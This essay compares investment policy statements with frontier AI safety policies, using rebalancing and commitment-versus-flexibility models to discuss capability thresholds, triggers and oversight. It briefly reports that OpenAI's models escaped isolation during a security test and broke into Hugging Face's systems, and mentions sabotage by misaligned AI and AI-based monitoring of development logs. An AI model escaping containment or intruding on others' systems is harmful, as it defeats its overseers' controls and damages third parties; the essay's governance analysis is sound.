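# Investment policy statements as a model for precommitment in AI lab safety policies

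## What investment policy statements and frontier safety policies are

An investment policy statement (IPS) is a written document that sets a portfolio's objectives, limits, target asset mix, responsibilities and review rules. Pension funds, university endowments, foundations and wealthy families use them to decide in calm markets what they will do when prices crash or soar. A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which model abilities require which safeguards or decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

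Investment policy statements and frontier safety policies are both forms of precommitment, a step someone takes now that makes a bad choice later more difficult or penalizes it. They address what economists call time inconsistency, which is preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, despite having learned nothing relevant in between. An investor resolves to hold shares through the next crash and then sells near the bottom. The managers of an AI company might resolve to keep a dangerous model back until they can secure it, and then judge the danger to be smaller when a rival is about to release. Investors have been writing rules against this problem for decades, and AI developers for a little over three years. No published work seems to compare the two kinds of document at length, so any correspondence between their parts is inferred from the texts and is not an accepted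 view in either profession.

### The parts of an investment policy statement

In May 2010, CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, published two guides to what an investment policy statement contains. *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* is for households and family trusts, and *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* is for pension funds, endowments and similar bodies. Both use the same four-part outline (scope and purpose, governance, objectives, and risk management) and illustrate each element with an invented clause.

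An IPS first identifies the investor and the assets it covers. The assets need to be listed because a family may hold joint accounts, charitable trusts and retirement savings, and the rules apply only to the assets named. The IPS then assigns duties. In a typical institutional clause, a board committee develops and approves the policy, while the investment staff carry it out and recommend changes. Outside firms acknowledge in writing that they have received the policy and accept its content.

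Investment policy statements express objectives as numbers where the drafter can supply them. One hypothetical foundation aims to earn at least 5 percent a year after inflation, measured over rolling periods of twelve quarters, to preserve its capital and purchasing power. The statements also describe the investor's risk tolerance. The Jensens, a fictional couple in the guide for individuals, consider a loss of more than 33 percent in any twelve months intolerable, and at that point their adviser should introduce "policies and procedures to minimize risk of further loss". This clause combines a precise trigger with a vague response, a combination that also appears in AI safety policies.

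The target mix is the share of the money that goes to each asset class, with an allowable range around each target. In CFA Institute's institutional example, an investment officer certifies every month that the portfolio stayed inside its ranges. The example also requires the custodian bank, the outside firm that holds the assets, to send an independent monthly account of them.

Rebalancing means trading a portfolio back to its target mix after prices have moved it away. CFA Institute asks drafters to record how far the mix may stray and how the trading will work, or to record that they have decided never to rebalance. Under the Jensens' clause, the adviser proposes trades on the first business day of each quarter and executes them within two business days of receiving the family committee's authorisation, skipping any trade worth less than $50,000. The family can therefore veto the trades,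 and it will feel most tempted to do so in the quarter when the rule matters most.

Finally, a committee might set aside part of each quarterly meeting to review the IPS, or an adviser might review it with the client at least once a year. Many details can go in an appendix, which the investor can revise without approving a whole new statement.

Most of the reasons CFA Institute gives for writing an IPS are administrative, such as accountability, reporting and the hiring of managers. Perhaps the most important, it says, is that an IPS offers "an objective course of action to be followed during periods of market disruption", when emotion or instinct might push the investor towards something less prudent. Charles Ellis, an American investment consultant and author of *Investment Policy* (1985), had already argued that a written policy protects a sound long-term plan from ad hoc revision, especially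 in bad periods, when its owners doubt it most.

### A rebalancing rule at work

Suppose an investor has a portfolio worth 100, with a target of 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds. The IPS allows a band of 5 points on either side of the target, so the investor doesn't have to act while shares make up 55 to 65 percent of the total. If shares fall 30 percent and bonds hold their value, the shares are worth 42 and the whole portfolio 82. Shares are then 51.2 percent of the total, which is outside the band. Sixty percent of 82 is 49.2, so the investor must sell 7.2 of bonds and buy 7.2 of shares, at a time when many investors are afraid to buy them.

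The size of the trade follows from the target and the price change alone. If *w* is the target weight of shares and *f* the fraction by which they fall, the purchase, as a fraction of the original portfolio, is

*w*(1 − *wf*) − *w*(1 − *f*) = *w*(1 − *w*)*f*.

With *w* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3 this gives 0.072, the 7.2 above. A 30 percent rise leads to a trade of the same size in the other direction. Shares climb to 78 out of 118, or 66.1 percent, and the investor sells 7.2 of a popular asset. The band determines when the trade happens. In this portfolio, shares cross the lower edge after falling about 18.5 percent and the upper edge after rising about 23.8 percent.

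The rebalancing rule keeps the portfolio's risk close to the level the investor chose when they could think clearly, but it doesn't guarantee a profit. If shares climb back to their old price after the trade, the rebalanced portfolio ends at 103.1, against 100 for one the investor left alone. If shares fall by another 30 percent instead, it ends at 67.2, against 69.4.

Rules in the same document can also conflict. If the Jensens held this 60/40 portfolio and bonds stayed flat, a 55 percent fall in shares would bring their total loss to the 33 percent mark. The rebalancing clause would then call for buying shares, while the clause on intolerable losses would point towards selling them. Someone has to decide beforehand which clause takes priority.

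### The if-then form of a frontier safety policy

Frontier safety policies are built around conditionals, which people in the field call "if-then commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" is the safeguard itself, plus what the developer must do in the meantime if the safeguard is not ready, such as delay training or withhold a release. A rebalancing rule hardly needs this fallback because the investor can buy the required shares the same afternoon, whereas a safeguard may take months of research, and the research may fail.

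One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. If an AI system can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve a set of protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), vetting for trusted users whom the company exempts from that screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls on the model itself.

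The meantime response has varied more than the thresholds have. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic used the if-then form at its strictest, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. Firm commitments to delay development now appear in an appendix on competitors and apply only in certain competitive situations.

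Two events in 2026 show this form in practice. In August, OpenAI warned that its next major model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its framework. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI disclosed the same month that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. The finding made the stronger safeguards for that level a requirement for the first time. The threshold, the finding and the consequence came in the order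 the form prescribes. The two-week pause came before the formal finding, so it looks more like caution than the rule taking effect.

Anthropic's policy fits the rebalancing example less neatly, because it sets out a programme of work where a rebalancing rule would state the size of the trade. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told prospective shareholders, in an amended prospectus, that it had met its threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. It based the finding on what it expected from future models. Its plans for this situation include logging all critical development work and having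 AI search the logs for threats, ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and externally reviewed reports. They do not include an automatic halt.

### The policies side by side

The table sets out the main terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as of late 2026. Both policies are still changing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, counting version 3.4 and those listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The breach occurred in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

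The OpenAI column draws on three company documents and one news article. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers how the company handles a model from training to release. The clause on rivals follows The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

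| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Thresholds | Four, each a description in words | Two levels, High and Critical |
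| Response | Company plans for each threshold; delay in certain competitive situations | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Who decides or oversees | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | Internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions; a board committee on safety and security oversees |
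| Competitor clause | Duty to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures | Option to adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in the Anthropic column has powers over seats on the company's board and a consulting role on the policy. Both companies adopted these policies voluntarily, though laws have begun to regulate the same area. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match Californian and European rules, and it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation.

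Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same structure but uses different terms. The September 2025 version sets thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", in areas that include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before an external launch.

### Mapping one document onto the other

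The two lab policies have counterparts to most of the administrative elements that the CFA Institute guides list for an IPS, but to fewer of the quantitative ones.

| Part of an IPS | Nearest part of a frontier safety policy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which investor, which assets | Which models, which dangers | Close |
| Duties of board, staff and advisers | Duties of executives, safety officers, board and trust | Close, but with no outside client |
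| Return objective | Anthropic's explanation of why benefits justify risks | Weak: no figure |
| Risk tolerance | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained; risk "sufficiently" minimised | Partial: words in place of a number |
| Target mix | None | No counterpart |
| Band around the target | None | No counterpart |
| Trigger: weight outside the band | Capability threshold | Close in form, far harder to measure |
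| Rebalancing trade | New safeguard, or delay until it is ready | Partial: no formula gives the amount |
| Custodian's independent accounts | Outside review of risk reports | Partial |
| Adviser's duty to report violations | Staff channels for reporting noncompliance | Close |
| Scheduled review of the text | New versions with a log of changes | Partial: Anthropic sets no fixed date |
| None | Competitor clause | No counterpart |

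The deepest gap is that frontier safety policies have no target mix. An IPS names a mix that the investor wants to get back to, and prices can push the portfolio away from it in either direction. A capability threshold is crossed in only one direction, as models grow more able, and no clause contemplates trading some of that ability away to restore an earlier balance. The real target is arguably a ratio, with protection keeping pace with capability, and Anthropic did write in 2025 that risk governance should be "proportional". On that reading, a lab rebalances whenever it adds safeguards or slows down. But capability and protection have no common unit, so the lab has to judge how much more protection is enough, whereas an investor can calculate the portfolio's mix because shares and bonds are priced in the same currency.

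Bands are a similar case. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a buffer, a safety margin between the models the company had tested and the level of danger, which it meant to define as a sixfold increase in the computing used for a model. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because testing methods were not yet good enough to support a confident figure. A buffer is easy to confuse with a band, but it makes the developer act early, while a band lets the investor wait.

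The match is better on timing. An IPS may have the adviser check the asset mix on fixed dates or act when the mix leaves its permitted range, and Anthropic does something like both. Every three to six months, regardless of events, it publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers its models pose and its protections against them. It must also produce a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly.

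Of the resemblances on paper, the independent account most needs checking against practice. A custodian bank counts the same shares and bonds as the investment staff, and the two totals should agree to the cent. An outside reviewer of an AI company is assessing a judgement. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined part of Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But from much the same evidence as Anthropic, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not declared met. Unless the LTBT requests such a review, the policy requires Anthropic to obtain one only if a report covers models beyond the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge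 the conclusions.

The parties differ too. In an IPS, the owner of the money typically approves rules for the people who handle it, and those people sign the document. An AI company writes its safety policy for itself, and its chief executive helps propose and apply the rules. The members of the public who would suffer in a catastrophe do not sign the policy.

The guides also offer no model for the competitor clause. Whether a 33 percent loss would ruin a pension fund's members does not depend on how another fund invests. For an AI developer, however, a rival's model may cause the harm whatever the developer does, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer making commitments that apply regardless of what other companies do.

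## Deciding what to bind in advance

Every clause in an investment policy statement or a frontier safety policy limits the freedom to respond to events. If the people in charge will judge as well later as they do now, and will know more by then, they lose by binding themselves. Defenders of fixed rules for central banks long faced this objection. Stanley Fischer wrote in a 1988 review of monetary policy that until 1977 discretion seemed able to do anything a rule could, since a central bank could always adopt a desirable policy without binding itself to it. Time inconsistency answers the objection because it is a reason to expect the later choice to be worse, even though the person making it knows at least as much.

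### How a good plan comes undone

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who picks the best plan for spending their money over time generally won't keep to it when free to reconsider, even if their income and wants turn out exactly as they expected. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra day of waiting reduces the present value of a reward by the same percentage.

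Suppose instead that someone values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days they must wait. They can have $100 in ten days or $120 in eleven. Today they value the $100 at 100/11, or $9.09, and the $120 at 120/12, or $10, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the tenth day, they value the $100 at $100 and the $120 at only $60, so they take the smaller sum, even though they have learned nothing new about the money. Someone who discounted rewards by a constant 10 percent per day would value the $120 at $108 on the tenth day and would wait as planned.

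Strotz described two remedies. The person can precommit, or plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. By the same reasoning, an AI company that doubts it could hold back a finished model might decide not to train it.

A government can have this problem without being impatient. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. Once houses stand there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government pays for defences it would have preferred never to need. Its goals stayed the same and it chose the best action at each stage, but it still did worse than if it had forbidden building on the plain. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* (2018) explains that the same logic applies to taxation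 and bank regulation.

Something similar could happen with an AI company. If investors and customers expect it to release every model it trains, they will finance data centres and sign contracts on that assumption. Holding back a dangerous model will then cost much more than if they had expected the company to be willing to do so.

### Binding oneself and influencing others

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took the title of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) from the best-known story of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax. To protect himself from his own later wishes, he has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

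In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in people who bind themselves to change what someone else does. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. The ropes hold Ulysses whether or not the Sirens know about them, but the burnt bridge deters an enemy only if the enemy notices it. If the enemy attacks anyway, the army has to fight when it would rather have retreated.

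A rebalancing rule restrains the investor's own later decisions. It works just as well if the investor keeps it private, and a large fund may prefer to do so because traders who knew its rebalancing dates could buy ahead of it. Frontier safety policies are public, and their clauses serve both to restrain the company and to influence others. A requirement to finish certain safeguards before release restrains the company's own managers, while a promise to slow down if others do is partly meant to influence rivals.

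How much damage an exception does depends on the safeguard's purpose. Suppose a company's board quietly waives a safeguard when the danger is negligible. The waiver does little damage if the safeguard was there only to restrain the managers. But if the company also wanted regulators or competitors to rely on it, they may stop believing the rest of the policy, even if the board had sound reasons.

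### Commitment against flexibility

The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models how much to bind in advance, using the example of a person who must divide money between spending now and saving. The person values having options because they expect to learn something relevant before choosing, such as whether they need an expensive repair, but would also like fewer options because they expect to feel tempted to spend too much. The problem is to decide which affordable choices to rule out beforehand.

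Need and temptation look alike from outside. Someone who overspends can always call it an emergency, so a rule that allows exceptions for emergencies will invite false claims. Amador and colleagues therefore modeled the earlier self as an employer writing a contract for a later self who has private information. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under conditions they specify, that minimum is the only restriction needed, and the person should be free to save any amount above it.

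Suppose a person has an income of 100, and the worst possible emergency would justify spending 70 of it, but temptation would lead them to spend 85. A rule requiring them to save at least 30 does no harm, because no real need could justify spending more than 70. Requiring them to save 35 would prevent more overspending, but it would also leave them too little to spend in the worst emergency. How much saving to require depends on how strong the temptation is and how often emergencies happen.

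For a safety policy, the nearest equivalent is a minimum level of protection that leaves the company free to be more careful, as OpenAI was when it paused training for two weeks though no rule yet required it. The model also suggests setting the minimum where no plausible benefit could justify going lower. Drafters can often agree on that point even when they disagree about the ideal level.

### A worked example

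The figures in this example are illustrative. A company will have to decide whether to release a model. Release brings a benefit *b*, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 150, and a harm *h* of 100. The company will learn *b* only when it has to decide. It should release the model only if *b* is more than 100. A decision-maker under pressure, however, counts only a fraction β of the harm, and so releases the model whenever *b* is more than 100β.

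If β is 0.6, the pressured decider goes ahead whenever the benefit is above 60. This is a mistake when the benefit is between 60 and 100, which happens in 40 cases out of 150, with an average loss of 20. Free choice therefore loses 5.3 per decision compared with perfect judgement. A flat ban wrongly blocks releases with a benefit between 100 and 150, which are a third of all cases, with an average loss of 25. The ban therefore loses 8.3 per decision, so free choice is better here, even though the decider ignores two-fifths of the harm.

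If β is 0.4, the decider makes a mistake in 60 cases out of 150, losing an average of 30 each time, so free choice loses an average of 12 per case. The ban still loses 8.3, so it is now better. The two are equal when β is 0.5.

If *B* is the largest possible benefit, free choice loses *h*²(1 − β)²/2*B* and the ban loses (*B* − *h*)²/2*B*. The ban is therefore better whenever (1 − β)*h*, the harm the decider ignores, is greater than *B* − *h*, the largest possible net gain from a release. A ban would be better for any β below 0.8 if *B* were 120, but never if *B* were 200, however strong the pressure. So the case for a flat ban depends as much on how beneficial the best exception could be as on how easily the people deciding give in to pressure.

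A third option is to allow release but penalize the decider for it. Suppose the penalty for overriding the ban is (1 − β)*h*, which is 40 when β is 0.6. The decider already counts 60 of the harm, so the penalty brings the total to 100. They then release the model only when the benefit exceeds 100, which is always the right choice.

This arrangement's value depends on whether the 40 is transferred or wasted. If it is transferred, as when an executive gives up a bonus that others receive, society loses nothing and the rule works perfectly. If it is wasted, as on months of paperwork that nobody reads, every justified release destroys 40 of value. One decision in three is a justified release, so the average loss is 13.3 per decision, which is worse than having no rule or the ban.

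| Average loss per decision | β = 0.6 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Flat ban | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Override charge, as a transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override charge, as pure waste | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

Nobody drafting a policy knows β, but a transfer works tolerably well even when the drafter misjudges it. A charge of 40 imposed on a decider whose β is really 0.4 leaves a loss of 1.3, compared with 12 under free choice. Waste is a bigger problem. When β is 0.6, the charge beats free choice only if less than 40 percent of it is waste. If all of it is waste, no charge in this example beats both free choice and a ban.

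That last result depends on the benefits being evenly spread. Ambrus and Egorov corrected two propositions in the paper by Amador and colleagues in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (2013). They also showed that "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody, can be part of the best contract when there are only two possible states of need. A burdensome and unproductive override procedure is therefore sometimes worth having, but a drafter would need a specific argument for it.

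### How strong the temptation is in finance

The example takes β as given. Investment advisers usually justify written policies by pointing to evidence that people trade badly when prices move. The most quoted figure comes from Morningstar, an investment research firm. Ptak (2026), in *Mind the Gap 2026*, estimated that US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds returned 9.9 percent a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7 percent. The 9.9 percent figure assumes a single purchase at the start. The 8.7 percent figure is an internal rate of return, the constant rate that turns the opening balance and every month's deposits and withdrawals into the closing balance, so periods when investors had more money in the funds count for more. Ptak pooled nearly 23,000 funds, including those that closed or merged along the way. The gap was 0.4 percentage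 points for the least volatile fifth of funds and 2.1 for the most volatile fifth, as we would expect if large price swings provoke bad trades.

But a gap can open without any bad trades, as Ptak acknowledges. If a fund doubles in one year and halves in the next, its total return is zero. A saver who follows a sensible plan of putting in 100 at the start of each year has 300 just after the second payment and 150 at the end, a loss of 50 on the 200 paid in.

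*Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the sample from Morningstar's previous edition, which had also reported a gap of 1.2 points, and found that poor timing cost investors only 0.10 percent a year. Riley, one of the co-authors, explains the discrepancy in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026) by imagining a world in which fund returns are random. Investors there who chase past winners will show a large gap because their money arrives after the good years, but the chasing doesn't affect their wealth, which depends only on returns after they invest.

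The correction seems right, since a purchase is badly timed only if poor returns follow it. But it applies to investors in aggregate, and some may still lose heavily. In the first US bitcoin funds, for instance, Ptak estimated that the average dollar invested lost about 5.8 percent a year between January 2024 and June 2026, while the funds themselves gained 8.5 percent a year. Investors put in the largest sums after the price had risen sharply and withdrew money as it fell, though part of the gap will also come from how it is measured. The typical fund investor loses little by trading freely, so a rule against ill-timed trading would save them little.

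Professional investors chase returns too. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) followed 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations responsible for pension plans and similar funds, from 1994 to 2003. The data covered 8,755 hiring decisions worth $627 billion, according to NAPA Net the Magazine, a trade publication for retirement plan advisers. The sponsors hired investment managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, and the margin then disappeared. *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* (LeCompte) summarises figures from an early draft of the study. Managers of domestic shares were ahead by a total of 12.0 percent over the three years before hiring and 0.7 percent over the three years after. Managers of international shares kept more of their lead, which fell from 15.5 percent to 9.8 percent.

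Goyal and Wahal also compared the results of newly hired managers with those of the fired managers they replaced. Sponsors would have done just as well by keeping the old managers, and switching had its own costs, which LeCompte puts at perhaps 1 to 2 percent.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), a later study, compared each manager that US sponsors hired with all the others they could have picked for the same job. It covered 5,245 decisions by 1,336 sponsors between 2002 and 2017. The hired managers trailed the alternatives by a total of 0.93 percent over three years, and public pension systems accounted for the whole shortfall. Personal connections between a manager and a sponsor raised the chance of hiring by 18 percent but did not improve later returns. These sponsors typically fix their allocation to each asset class before they begin a search, so the return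 chasing happened in the choice of manager, which the allocation had left open.

None of these studies observed what the investors had planned beforehand, so none measured time inconsistency directly. Research summarised by CFA Institute (2018) comes closer, because it compared what plan sponsors expected of their managers with where they sent their money. The sponsors allocated money based on past performance and consultants' recommendations, and their own expectations had only a marginal influence. The researchers concluded that sponsors act this way for the personal and professional benefits. A trustee who hires last year's best performer can defend the choice more easily if things go wrong. In the example, β represents this tendency to have a view of the right choice but give it less than its full weight.

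But replacing a manager is not always a mistake. In another study that CFA Institute summarised, the funds that sponsors dropped did significantly worse afterwards than their replacements, though both trailed their benchmark. A rule against ever changing managers would have blocked those decisions too.

### Which lab decisions have the same shape

AI companies have made few decisions of this kind, and most of them in private, so no one can run a similar study. Anyone assessing whether a lab's decision resembles a panicked sale has to judge by the decision's structure.

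Releasing a finished model is the clearest case for a rule set in advance. Waiting immediately costs the company sales it can count, whereas the harm from release is uncertain and comes later. The pressure to release is also predictable. When managers write the policy, they know that a competitor may be about to launch when they apply it, and that launch would give them no evidence about how dangerous their own model is. The same reasoning applies to stopping a training run halfway, since the company has already spent much of the money by then.

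Deciding whether a model has met a capability threshold also belongs in this group, although it looks like a purely scientific question. Someone who wants to release a model can interpret an ambiguous test result generously instead of breaking the rule. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early-warning threshold shows how much room there is for judgement. It doesn't prove that pressure affected the judgement, because careful people can interpret the same uncertain evidence differently.

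Anthropic's decision in 2024 to drop its sixfold buffer looks more like an honest change of mind. The company could learn the limits of its tests only by trying to use them, and its reason would have been just as good if it had had no competitors. Its later move away from commitments that apply regardless of what other companies do is harder to classify. Anthropic could have argued in 2023 that a rival's model may cause the harm anyway, but it did not yet know how rivals and governments would behave, and it could reasonably revise its policy on that evidence. Both changes reduced what Anthropic had committed to do, so an outsider cannot rule out convenience as a motive.

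Probability theory offers a partial test of whether a company's estimate of a danger is honest. The company should not be able to predict which way an honest estimate will move. A manager who puts the risk at 10 percent today but expects to put it at 5 percent by launch day should lower the estimate now or explain what will reduce the danger. Estimates that fall before every launch would suggest that something other than evidence is moving them. The estimates being compared must assume the same safeguards, because better protection is a legitimate reason for a lower figure. A company could also borrow the method of the plan sponsor research and ask staff to record forecasts before each decision, so that its board could see whether the decisions follow them.

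Even a perfect record of forecasts would leave β ambiguous. A company may count only 60 percent of a harm because launch-day pressure distorts its judgement, or because the other 40 percent falls on outsiders and it never counts that share. In the second case, its preferences are the same in calm times as under pressure, so it would refuse a stricter rule and only an outsider could impose one. Amador and colleagues point out that their analysis also covers externalities (costs that fall on third parties) and a paternalist who sets rules for someone else. An investor who sells in a crash mostly hurts themselves, so they have a reason to sign a rule against it. A lab has that reason only for the share of the harm it cares about when it is calm.

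The best decisions to bind in advance are those where the company can easily foresee the pressure it will face and will learn little between writing the rule and applying it. Examples include a requirement to complete the dangerous-capability tests before announcing a launch date and a minimum standard for protecting the model from theft. The choice of tests is a poorer fit because researchers are still learning which tests work, and a list fixed two years earlier could oblige the company to run the wrong ones. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued more broadly against rigid commitments.

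## Choosing the trigger and who measures it

A rule made in advance needs a trigger, and somebody has to decide whether events have met it. An investor can calculate a portfolio's weights from market prices that other people set, but an AI company judges for itself whether its models have crossed a capability threshold, and it bears much of the cost if it decides that they have.

### Calendars and bands

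An investor with a calendar trigger compares the portfolio's asset mix with its target on fixed dates, such as the last day of each quarter, and trades back to the target. An investor with a band trigger acts on any day when the mix leaves its permitted range.

A calendar trigger is hard to evade because nobody can dispute the date, but it can miss large market moves between dates. US shares fell by about a third in under five weeks in February and March 2020 and had recovered by August, so an investor who checked only in December would have missed the chance to buy cheaply. A band catches such a fall, but someone has to monitor the portfolio and the drafter has to choose the band's width.

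If *w* is the target weight of shares, *d* is the distance from the target to the edge of the band, and bonds hold their value, shares reach the lower edge after falling by *d*/[*w*(1 − *w* + *d*)] and the upper edge after rising by *d*/[*w*(1 − *w* − *d*)]. For a 60 percent target, this gives:

| Band on either side | Fall in shares that triggers a trade | Rise that triggers a trade |
|---|---|---|
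| 1 point | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 5 points | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| 10 points | 33.3% | 55.6% |

Suppose monthly share returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percent. A portfolio that starts the month on target would then end it outside a 1-point band about one month in three. The investor would pay for many false alarms, which are trades that the following month's prices would have made unnecessary. A 10-point band would produce very few false alarms, but share prices could rise by half, taking shares to 69 percent of the portfolio, before the investor responded to the extra risk. Many investors compromise by checking on fixed dates and trading only if the mix is outside its range.

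Anthropic faced a similar choice over how often to test its models. Until October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic changed this to six months, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently the algorithms use it. The company had found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test often at the expense of quality.

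An investor in listed shares and bonds chooses a rebalancing band by weighing trading costs against the risk of drifting from the target weights. The band needs no allowance for error in measuring those holdings, because they have market prices. Endowments that own private companies or buildings lose some of this advantage, since appraisers or fund managers estimate the values, often months late. An AI company is like an investor who owns only such assets and appraises them itself.

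### From a danger to a threshold

To write a capability threshold, a developer starts with a way AI could cause a catastrophe and asks what currently makes that difficult. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, Anthropic says the obstacle is a shortage of experts. It sets the threshold at the point where a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use a model instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred specialists.

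The developer needs evidence about whether a model has reached that level, but it can't hire such a team to find out. It has to use substitutes, such as exam questions, simulated projects or trials with volunteers on harmless tasks, and judge how well the results apply to the real case. Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance. In 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

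That change matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the redesign of the company's policy, gives an example in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic would have left those protections off the whole time.

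Tests can also stop being informative when models score close to the maximum. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model had nearly reached the maximum score on all its tests of AI research ability, according to comments by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk reproduced in *wunan's shortform*. In the same document, the model's heaviest users reported a median doubling of their productivity. Wijk suspected that they were exaggerating, but said Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Because the tests could measure little further improvement, the company had to rely more on surveys and on the trend in its models' overall performance.

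### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024 because it was concerned that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate the dangers. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of junior researchers and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In November 2026 it declared that the threshold in version 3.4 of the policy had been met, and the exact wording of that threshold matters a good deal.

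Models would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if they could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost. An observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet it, if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

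AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace gives an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years of progress. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

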